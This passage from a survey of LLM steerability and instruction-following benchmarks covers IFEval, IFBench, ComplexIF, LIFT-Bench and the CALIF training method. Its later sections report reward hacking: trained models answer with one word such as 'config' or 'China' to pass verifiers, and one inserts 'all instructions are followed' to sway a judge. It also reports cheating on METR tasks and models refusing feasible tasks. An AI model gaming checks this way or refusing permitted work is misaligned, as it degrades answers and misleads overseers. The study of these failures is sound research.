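STEER-BENCH, the multiple-choice test built on opposed Reddit forums, does not include a baseline in its score. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with 30 pairs of forums and varied the guidance: no context, examples on other topics, the forum's name, examples on the same topic, or the name plus those examples. Examples on the same topic helped nearly every model. Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models generally scored higher, although Qwen's scores levelled off or fell between 32 and 72 billion parameters in many subject areas. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, did poorly with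 every kind of guidance.

The two Claude models did best when the prompt gave only the forum's name. They presumably knew from training what such a forum's members think, and the examples added nothing useful, so for them the test largely measures knowledge. On questions about abortion, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 81% and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 28%, a gap that could reflect either knowledge or steerability. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answer key, which may favour models that resemble it. However, when four people familiar with Reddit answered a sample of the questions, their pooled answers agreed well with the key.

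### From a general aim to an exact word

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark that sets each target at three levels of specificity. At the broadest level, the target is what to express, such as autonomy. At the middle level, it is how to express it, such as by presenting decisions as self-made. At the narrowest level, it is specific wording, such as the term "self-authored". There are eight targets at each level for personality, sentiment and features of language. An LLM judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the user's question and fluency. The harmonic mean of the scores is low if any one of them is low, so a model can't do well if it expresses the target but ruins the answer.

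The benchmark compares prompting with activation steering in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored around 3.0 at every level. The usual activation steering method scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the narrowest. A version that learned its edit from examples fell from 2.94 to 1.72 over the same range.

Xu and colleagues summarise this as control degrading at finer levels, but that describes the activation methods much better than the prompts. Unsurprisingly, a prompt can get a model to include a particular word, since the prompt contains it. An activation edit that pushes a model toward a general trait can't easily single out one word. SteerEval shows that a model's apparent steerability depends on the technique, and that a more precise target isn't always harder to reach.

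### Why the results differ

The persona probes suggest that larger models steer better, while the rewriting probe found little improvement in total error. Much of this disagreement comes from what each test measures. If the worked example were scored by shift from baseline, the rewrite would look good because it moved 0.3 of the requested 0.4, and the score would miss the change in formality. Neither Miehling and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured what else changed when a model adopted a persona. In the rewriting probe, larger models had less miscalibration, which a shift score could detect, but hardly less of the error that a shift score misses.

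The persona tests also don't penalize overshooting. Larger models encode more information about the people they imitate, which helps with a persona but not with making a text slightly less formal. Determining whether steerability in general grows with capability requires comparing many models. These probes mainly show that the answer can depend on which score is used.

### Newer models and more than one turn

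Chang and colleagues published their results in March 2026, but the newest models they tested date from spring 2025. Nobody appears to have run the same probe on a model released in 2026. Some related tests use newer models.

*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three commercial models from the second half of 2025 could write reading passages of a set length and difficulty. They measured difficulty as the average of four readability formulas, and a passage passed if it fell within a band such as grades 10 to 12. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash passed 31.6% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 21.1%. Length was much closer to the target, within 7% to 12% on average, though the system helped by asking for extra words at the easier levels and retrying when a passage was too short or too long.

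Passages for the two easiest levels came out about two or three grades too easy. Those for grades 10 to 12 came out around grade 17, and those for the two hardest levels scored 9 to 12 grades above the middle of their bands. The models evidently understood which way to go but went too far, so they were badly miscalibrated. Long words in subjects such as climate adaptation may have raised the scores further.

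The same researchers then used a program to steer the model. The program measured an existing passage, told the model to replace words or restructure sentences, and kept an edit only if it moved the score toward the band and preserved enough of the names, numbers and keywords. GPT-5 mini now reached the band 92.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 98.8%, in fewer than two rounds of editing on average. Editing an existing passage may have been easier than writing one from scratch, and success was measured with the same formulas that guided the edits. The content check would also miss an edit that turned an increase of 20% into a decrease. Still, the models could clearly write passages in these bands, and with a little feedback they needed far fewer attempts than with best-of-128. Tests that allow only one turn, as nearly all of these probes do, will therefore underestimate what a patient user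 with a reliable measure can get.

Models don't always change their answers in the requested direction either. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) examined how answers to 459 research questions changed with the requested complexity. Length changed in the right direction in at least 92% of cases for every model. For one change of level, the amount of jargon also changed in the right direction in 86% to 100% of cases. For another, it did so in only 44% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 80% when Claude reasoned before answering.

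Programming provides the clearest evidence that side effects persist in models from 2026. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), models repaired programs with a known smallest possible fix, so any further change could be measured. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, produced working repairs for 82% of the tasks, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7, which also repaired programs reliably. Running the repaired programs would not have revealed this difference. The prompt asked only for a fix, so these figures measure the models' default behavior, not how well they follow a request to leave the rest of the code alone.

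## Instruction-following benchmarks: how many requirements hold at once

Each request in the rewriting probe specified targets for three attributes of a text. Ordinary requests often contain more requirements, such as a length, a layout, a tone, facts to include and words to avoid. An answer that meets most of them may be no use to someone who needs them all. Instruction-following benchmarks measure how often models meet such requirements. Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 also vary how many requirements apply at once, or how much of the text the requirements cover.

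### How a program grades an answer

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives a sample request for a short essay about renewable energy with four constraints. The essay must not contain the letter "e". It must have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each. No word can be longer than eight characters. The words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" must all appear.

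A small program called a verifier checks each constraint. One verifier searches the essay for the letter "e", and another counts its paragraphs and sentences. A third measures the length of every word, and a fourth looks for the three required words. Each returns pass or fail, and the same essay always gets the same result.

Suppose a model writes an essay that meets every requirement except that it uses the word "the" once. It has satisfied three constraints out of four but failed the task. Over m tasks with k constraints each, let s be 1 for a satisfied constraint and 0 for a broken one. Then:

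constraint-level pass rate = (sum of every s) / (m × k)

task-level pass rate = (number of tasks in which every s is 1) / m

The essay scores 75% in the first average and zero in the second. None of the four verifiers tests whether the essay is about renewable energy, so an essay on another subject could pass all four.

### From IFEval to rubrics

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of grading with IFEval, as an alternative to human graders, who were slow and expensive, and language model graders, which could be biased or make mistakes. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types, such as a minimum length or a keyword that must appear three times. Researchers can report results at the constraint or task level, with either strict or loose checking. Loose checking accepts common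 variations in how an answer meets a constraint (*GAPO*, 2025).

In early 2024, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* listed an average of 48.5% across IFEval's four scores for its 7-billion-parameter model, the second-highest among models of its size. Leading models now score close to 100%, according to *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. A high score may also partly reflect training on IFEval's 25 types of instruction.

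*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested that possibility with IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint in about 300 prompts. The types include word limits, counting, copying, and manipulating sentences, words and characters, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). A model that has learned to follow instructions in general should handle an unfamiliar constraint about as well as a familiar one of equal difficulty. Most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints instead of learning the general skill.

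*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that Qwen2.5-7B scores 71% on IFEval and 27% on IFBench. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because many IFBench constraints are also harder. One requires a story whose 26 sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. The paper that introduced IFBench acknowledges that its constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived", because the benchmark includes only constraints that a program can check.

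*AdvancedIF* (2025) tests requirements that programs can't check. People wrote its 1,645 prompts, which include long conversations and system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. For each prompt, they wrote a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions such as whether the answer keeps to a persona. An LLM judge then answers these questions. The prompts average between six and ten questions each, so they are closer to real requests than IFEval's are, but the scores depend on the judge.

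### One to twelve constraints at once

IFEval has at most three constraints per prompt and IFBench at most two, which is too few to show where models start to drop requirements. Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (August 2026), goes up to twelve. A program draws k constraints at random from 36 types, fills in details such as the word limit, and discards combinations that contradict each other. The ranges for these details are the same for every k, so individual constraints don't become stricter as k grows. Vasileva tested 15 models with 369,753 checks, all done by verifiers.

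With a single constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. As constraints were added, the average constraint-level pass rate closely followed a simple formula:

constraint-level pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each extra constraint therefore made the others about 8% less likely to hold. For eight constraints, the formula gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or about 41%. Vasileva fitted the formula to results for one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by 0.2 percentage points on average.

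The task-level rate fell much faster. Models met all eight constraints only 5.7% of the time, and all twelve 1.4% of the time. The constraint-level rates of individual models, in percent, show how much the average hides:

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Task-level rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
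| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, but it still failed more than half of its tasks with seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models began failing more than half of theirs at three constraints or fewer. Success with one constraint was a poor predictor of success with many. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4.7 with one constraint but much worse with four.

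As constraints were added, models kept following some much more reliably than others. They avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time across all values of k, because the rest of the answer doesn't make that harder. They almost always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so only 54% of the time overall. Pass rates for structural constraints like this one fell from their starting level twice as fast as pass rates for constraints on particular letters and words.

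Many failures were near misses. For the rule that no word may appear twice, answers averaged 79% on Vasileva's partial-credit score, but only 28% passed. A model that repeats one word has evidently interpreted the rule correctly. How much this failure matters depends on what the user needs, but software that reads the output may reject it.

Vasileva also wrote 444 impossible requests, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Faced with this kind of contradiction, models included the required words at least 73% of the time and respected the letter ban at most 7% of the time. Someone who accidentally writes conflicting instructions like these can therefore predict fairly well which one a model will drop, even though the request gives neither one priority.

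### Room to answer and marks around the answer

Some failures in these results came from limits on response length rather than from the difficulty of the constraints. Vasileva capped each response, including any reasoning the model wrote out first, at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) for most models and 16,384 for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth under the lower cap and second under the higher one. With a higher cap, DeepSeek V4 Pro began failing most tasks at five constraints instead of three.

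Models also had to put their final answer between markers so that the verifiers could find it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the markers were missing, the verifiers checked everything the model had written, including its reasoning, which often broke the constraints. Omitting the markers is also a failure to follow an instruction, but a different one from losing track of twelve constraints.

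In an audit of an earlier version, Vasileva found that some models had kept the forbidden letter "j" out of an essay but then used it in a note saying they had avoided it. The markers and other corrections removed most such errors. The verifier for one ordering puzzle still fails some correct lists because it can't read their layout.

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer helped some models, as did giving it five attempts and counting any success, but neither moved the 50% point by more than two constraints. Five attempts produced only about two fifths of the improvement expected from five independent attempts, because models tended to fail the same tasks again. Repeated sampling produced much better answers in the rewriting probe, but that probe gave credit for getting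 closer to a target, while this benchmark requires every check to pass.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that constraint failures are "nearly independent". If so, for a given number of constraints, breaking one hardly changes a model's chance of breaking another, and the chance of meeting all of them is close to the product of the chances of meeting each one.

The published averages seem to contradict this. If each of eight constraints held independently 41% of the time, all eight would hold together about 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸). The observed figure is 5.7%, roughly 70 times higher.

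But pooled averages can't show whether failures are independent, because they mix very different models. If one model meets each constraint 90% of the time, another meets each 20% of the time, and all failures are independent, the first meets all eight constraints 43% of the time (0.9⁸) and the second almost never does. Their average is about 21.5%. Raising their pooled per-constraint rate of 55% to the eighth power gives 0.8%, which is about 25 times too low even though the failures are independent.

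Vasileva avoids this mistake in her main evidence. For 601 pairs of constraints, she calculated how strongly failures on one were associated with failures on the other, separately for each model and number of constraints, then took the median across models. The mean was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always fail together. The strongest links, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also fails an acrostic that needs one sentence for each letter of a word.

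Weak correlations between failures can still add up, since eight constraints form 28 pairs. If a model meets each constraint 80% of the time and the failures are independent, it meets all eight 17% of the time. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for such cases, gives 24%.

Individual models depart from independence by similar amounts or more. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints when given six. If failures were independent, it would have met all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time, since its rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7, given five constraints, would have met them all 33% of the time if failures were independent, but its actual rate was also at least 50%. For eight constraints, applying the same calculation to each of the 15 models and averaging the results gives 1.5%. Differences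 between models therefore explain some, but not all, of the gap between 0.08% and 5.7%.

The rest suggests that failures cluster in particular answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the possible tasks they failed. A refusal breaks most constraints at once, and a missing answer marker can too. Taking the median across models would hide clustering that is strong in only a few of them. Discarding contradictory combinations could also contribute if it leaves easy constraints together more often than chance would.

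Vasileva compares task-level success with the rate expected if models met each constraint independently, and finds that models beat this prediction at every number of constraints from one to eleven. This can't be a valid test of independence, because the largest difference, 26 points, occurs with one constraint, when there is no other constraint to depend on. The prediction apparently uses each constraint's average pass rate across all tasks, regardless of how many constraints they have, and that average is too low for tasks with few constraints.

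The measured drop from 70.7% to 1.4% still stands, but multiplying a constraint-level score by itself underestimates how often every requirement will hold, sometimes by a large factor. The formula also shows each constraint becoming less likely to hold as the list grows, so "independent" doesn't mean that extra constraints leave the others unaffected.

### Constraints spread over a conversation

People don't usually state all their requirements at the start. ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, spreads them across a conversation and tests whether the final answer satisfies them all. Its verifiable tasks have four to ten user messages and one to three constraints drawn from IFBench. A second set of tasks uses rubrics modelled on AdvancedIF.

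To make sure that each verifiable task was possible, the researchers kept it only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met every constraint in at least one of up to eight answers. They then tested 14 models, with one answer per task. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 48.4% of the verifiable tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

In one task involving a poem, an early message required an unquoted explanation after every quoted word, and a later message required each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule and almost followed the second, but the verifier failed the response because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light".

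On average, models completed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Most models kept about a third of their single-constraint success rate at three constraints, whether they started at 16% or 41%, while the two Gemini models kept about half. As in Vasileva's results, models met all their constraints more often than they would if success on each constraint were independent, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making every constraint in them hard to meet. In the sample they used to study this, all 14 models failed the same 36% of tasks.

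Conversation length had no detectable effect on success, which rose by 0.5 points per extra message, about one standard error. Models followed constraints from the opening message as reliably as those given just before the final answer. The design may have made remembering easier, though. A strong model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation in advance, and in the poem task those replies already followed the rules, so they served as examples. Xu and colleagues also note that accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations in another benchmark, SEQUOR.

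Reasoning before answering helped much more than size did. It raised the share of tasks Qwen3.5 27B completed from 22.3% to 37.6%, though responses averaged thousands of tokens instead of about 700. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 completed 14.8% of the tasks and the 27-billion version 22.2%. Switching on reasoning doesn't change the parameters, so the 27-billion version was capable of some answers it had seemed unable to give.

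This also makes the ranking hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues ran the commercial models with reasoning and most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without it. Qwen3.5 27B trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by nine points in the main comparison, but with reasoning on, it scored higher than Claude's 31.5%. Although the sampling settings weren't identical, the order of the models depends on how researchers run them.

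Models did much better on the rubric tasks. They satisfied 90.6% of individual rubric items and between 53.0% and 76.5% of whole tasks. Average success again fell as the number of requirements grew, from 75.7% on tasks with up to three items to 28.3% on those with 15 or more.

No model led on both sets. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the rubric tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second. In one rubric task, the system prompt set the model's knowledge of social media to end in early 2023 and required it to admit this if asked about later trends. Gemini kept the requested playful tone but gave confident advice about what was popular in June 2024. The two rankings were still similar overall, with a correlation of 0.92, so the sets do not measure entirely separate skills.

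### One section or the whole text

LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues released in October 2026, varies where a constraint applies. In most of its tasks, a model drafts a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In a sample task about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the section on history must be in German and cover the tournament's origins. The other tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole text. The benchmark has 784 tasks, and the researchers ran each one eight times on 17 models.

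GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when constraints applied to single sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole text, although the whole-text tasks had far fewer constraints. Most models also scored lower on the whole-text tasks. Among tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models compared still did significantly worse on the whole-text ones.

GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, appears to be an exception because of the number of constraints rather than any special difficulty with sections. It scored 0.59 on section tasks and 0.71 on whole-text tasks, but its section scores fell from 0.71 on short documents with few constraints to 0.47 on those with the most. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document lowered its score for a section by 5.5% per step in density, even when the number of constraints on that section stayed the same, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5.

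Scope may not fully explain the drop. The section tasks list their constraints as bullet points under each section's name, while the whole-text tasks put them into running prose. Bullet points may be easier for a model to follow regardless of scope. The researchers also didn't check for conflicts across all of a task's constraints. In the hockey example, the German section must contain the English word "tournament" at least three times, which is possible but awkward, and other combinations may be worse.

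GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were built from the same base model and differ only in post-training. Both average 0.86 on section tasks, but on whole-text tasks GLM-5.2 scores 0.78 and GLM-5.3 scores 0.60. The drop evidently comes from post-training, not from the base model's knowledge, although the results don't show which part of the training caused it.

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 on LIFT-Bench but fails most of Vasileva's seven-constraint tasks. These results aren't directly comparable because they use different scoring rules. LIFT-Bench gives a weighted share of the constraints met, with 10% for following the outline and 90% for everything else, so a document can break several constraints and still score well. If a document has 20 constraints and each holds 96% of the time independently, all of them hold only 44% of the time.

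The choice of constraints also matters. With two constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 80.2% of the individual constraints in Vasileva's benchmark and 46.9% in ComplexIF. It had reasoning switched on in ComplexIF, so a lack of reasoning can't explain the lower figure. ComplexIF uses IFBench's constraints, many of which require exact control over word position, and combines them with the demands of a conversation.

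Results also differ across the benchmarks on whether adding constraints makes each one harder to meet. Vasileva found that the share of individual constraints met fell steadily. In ComplexIF, that share stayed between 33% and 40%, and Xu and colleagues conclude that individual constraints don't get harder. This may be because of how they chose tasks. Vasileva kept any logically possible combination, while Xu and colleagues kept only those that a strong model had solved. A very hard constraint is more likely to pass that filter alone than with two others, so the larger tasks may contain easier constraints. ComplexIF also stops at three constraints, where Vasileva's formula predicts a fall of only about 11 points.

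When a program can't check a requirement, the score also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same answers against rubrics. A tested model's score varied by 5.0 to 8.7 points depending on the judge. The judges ranked the tested models almost identically but agreed only moderately on individual items after correction for chance. A rubric score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model graded it.

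The judge in LIFT-Bench, Gemma 4 31B, has similar limits. Goldstein and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels on 305 answers and got an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they showed it the whole request and response instead of only the relevant passage, the score fell to 0.54. The judge then accepted 292 of the 305 answers, while people had accepted 227. This leniency with long texts would tend to raise scores on whole-text tasks, so it probably isn't the reason those scores are low.

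ComplexIF's rubric tasks come closest to separating steerability from capability, though only for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude helped write every task, and Xu and colleagues kept a task only if Claude had met its whole rubric in at least one of up to eight attempts. This filter probably helps explain why Claude ranked first, since it removed tasks that Claude couldn't solve but not tasks that Claude could solve and other models couldn't. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Claude led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 1.6 points.

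The same filter means that inability can't easily explain Claude's own failures. When Claude answered each task once more, it met the full rubric 76.5% of the time on average across the three judges, and 82.0% when it was the judge, so it failed roughly one in five tasks that it had apparently passed before. Some of the original passes may have been grading errors, and the conditions weren't quite the same, because Claude also rewrote the earlier replies in each conversation during the filtering.

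## How scores for instruction following and for competence distort each other

An essay on the wrong subject could pass all four verifiers in the renewable-energy example. IFBench has the same weakness, so a model can earn a high score for instruction following with useless answers. Conversely, on a test of competence, a model that knows an answer may get no credit because it wrote the answer in the wrong format.

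### Empty answers that pass

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on requests from IFBench with and without the added constraints. Verifiers checked whether responses met the constraints, and three language models rated, from 1 to 10, how well each response answered the underlying request. Every model was rated well on the requests alone. Ratings fell when constraints were added, and fell most for the models that satisfied constraints most often.

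DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which the judges scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges gave this response 2.00, but the verifier passed it because it contains five numbers. Artificial Analysis, which publishes widely used comparisons of AI models, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, so a response like this would count as a complete success.

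Some of the pattern across models would appear even without such failures. Any answer will get worse if every word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet, so a model that ignores the rule will write a better answer than one that obeys it. The judges also gave credit for depth, which counts against any answer that a constraint keeps short. But a good explanation can easily contain five numbers, so the constraint doesn't excuse DeepSeek's response.

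### Why verifier rewards produce them

Developers also use verifiers as rewards in training. Yoon and colleagues explain the result by splitting the target in two. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. Training should favour responses that are probable given both x and c. By Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises

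log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the response meets the constraints. The second measures how likely the response would be given only the request, without the constraints, which roughly indicates whether it answers the request at all. The verifier reward is the share of constraints satisfied, so it represents only the first term. If a model can meet a constraint more easily by abandoning the request, the reward does not penalize it for doing so. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the model does less of what the reward was meant to encourage.

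Yoon and colleagues used verifier rewards to train two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. On average across these five configurations, the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the quality score fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

One prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code, with no word used more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sound explanation that passed and scored 7 for quality. After training, its whole response was "config", which also passed but scored 1. On prompts that a model passed both before and after training, quality fell by 1.26 points on average. The constraints can't have forced that loss, since the same model had already met them with better answers. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterward, quality fell by 2.05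 points.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the 2025 paper that introduced IFBench, reported the problem. Training Tülu 3 on verifier rewards raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 84.3 to 83.2. So the training damaged the model's answers to everyday requests much more than its mathematical competence.

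In an extreme example from the same paper, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most. The answer had to be at least 972 words long and include "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The over-trained model repeatedly printed those five words in bold, with no calculation.

### Rewarding likelihood within limits

One possible remedy is to reward the missing term as well, using a frozen copy of the model from before this training to calculate how likely each response would be given the request alone. When Yoon and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

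Their own method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training starts, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The frozen copy scores both answers by their average log-likelihood per token, given the request alone. Call the score of the constrained answer ℓ₀ and that of the unconstrained answer ℓ₁, which is normally higher. During training, each new response falls into one of three regions:

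- Below ℓ₀, the response is a less likely answer to the request than the one the model gave under the same constraints before training. It keeps its verifier reward but gets no bonus.
- Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it gets the verifier reward plus a bonus of 0.1, as long as it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it is more predictable than the model's unconstrained answer, which suggests repetition. It gets nothing, even if it satisfies every constraint.

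Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9, and three responses each satisfy the only constraint. A one-word response at −5 earns 1.0, a real explanation at −1.2 earns 1.1, and a phrase repeated for a page at −0.4 earns 0. A real explanation that breaks the constraint also earns 0, far less than the one-word response that satisfies it. The bonus presumably works by separating responses that all satisfy the constraint, since the training method compares several responses to the same prompt.

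Across the five configurations, CALIF raised satisfaction to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59. That is less than half the gain in satisfaction from verifier rewards alone, although many of the extra passes were poor answers. The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each part contributes:

| Reward | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Verifiers only | 41.44 | 2.16 |
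| Verifiers plus unlimited likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 |

The models trained with CALIF also improved on 40 of 45 measures from three benchmarks that grade answers against rubrics, while those trained on verifier rewards alone improved on only 14. Training on verifier rewards alone therefore raised IFBench scores mostly without making the models better at following instructions in general.

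CALIF preserves a model's existing quality, and an average of 4.59 out of 10 is not high. Yoon and colleagues also tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and the other models that showed the problem are far larger.

### Putting the task into the reward

Other remedies use a second model to check whether the response does the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* added a reward model's rating to the verifier reward. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score was 30 instead of 44.6. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) added a check that the response serves the intent of the request, along with trap instructions that reveal when a model takes shortcuts.

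Goldstein and colleagues changed the training tasks. In LIFT-Train, the training counterpart of LIFT-Bench, the content a section must cover is one of the constraints, and an LLM judge checks it. They compared LIFT-Train with IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench. In IFTrain, rewards come only from verifiers.

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on IFTrain, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. Asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full marks. With LIFT-Train, median length stayed between 389 and 534 words. LIFT-Train's tasks require whole documents, which would keep answers long anyway, but training on a version with prompts more like IFTrain's didn't cause such a sharp drop in length either.

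The scores after 180 steps, in percent, suggest that LIFT-Train avoided the hacking without teaching much that carried over to other tests:

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Goldstein and colleagues say that a response which meets every formatting constraint but isn't a meaningful document scores almost nothing. Their formula seems to allow a higher score than that. Content requirements and requirements such as keywords, language and capital letters together make up 90% of the score. If half of these requirements concern content, a response that met everything else would still score about 0.55. But a real document can score higher under their formula, whereas no response can score higher than "China" under IFTrain.

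This kind of reward depends on the accuracy of its judge. The LIFT judge accepted 45 of the 78 answers that human reviewers had rejected. Models can also learn to influence a judge. In early training runs for *AdvancedIF*, a model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge rewarded them. Adding two criteria to make the judge check for such remarks solved the problem in those experiments.

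### Right answers in the wrong format

Conversely, failing to follow instructions can lower a model's score on a capability test. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The prompt asked for a list or for one answer per line, without numbering. The scoring program matched answers by position, so a model could lose credit for correct answers if it left out a line or added a stray label.

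The researchers then wrote a program that removed labels and repaired lists but didn't supply missing answers. The scores below combine exact matches with partial overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | As written | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

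GLM-5.2 appeared far less capable than Kimi K2.6 almost entirely because of formatting. Gemini also moved ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, though a four-point lead means little on so few problems.

Sánchez and colleagues also held a competition for models small enough to run on one modest chip. The winning entry more than doubled the organisers' best baseline score with the same 14-billion-parameter model by changing how it generated and processed answers. None of the top six entries had the model write out its reasoning, partly because the extra text made the answers harder to extract. So the answer format affected how the models tried to solve the problems, as well as how the program scored their answers.

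Sometimes the wording of an instruction causes a low score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a multiple-choice cybersecurity test whose prompt ended "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'". Gemma 4 wrote "ANSWER: X", with a literal X, over and over until it ran out of room. It scored 4.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for other models. That score measures neither its knowledge of cybersecurity nor any unwillingness to follow instructions.

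Benchmarks also differ in how they treat unreadable answers. Suppose a model gives 80 readable answers to 100 questions, and 72 of them are correct. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong because they partly reflect instruction following, so the model would score 72%. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, so the model would score 90%. The second score is closer to capability only if the unreadable answers would have been right about as often as the others. In the second paper, 99.9% of answers were readable, so leaving out the rest hardly affected its results.

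How a benchmark scores format errors matters more for weaker models. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, gives zero to any run that breaks the required format. Frontier models broke it in 1 of 308 runs, and low-cost models in 33 of 462. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) publishes the share of readable answers beside its accuracy scores, so readers can distinguish unreadable answers from wrong ones.

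Disobedience can also raise a capability score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to a July 2026 report in eWEEK, a technology news site, the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable.

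### Enforcing the format

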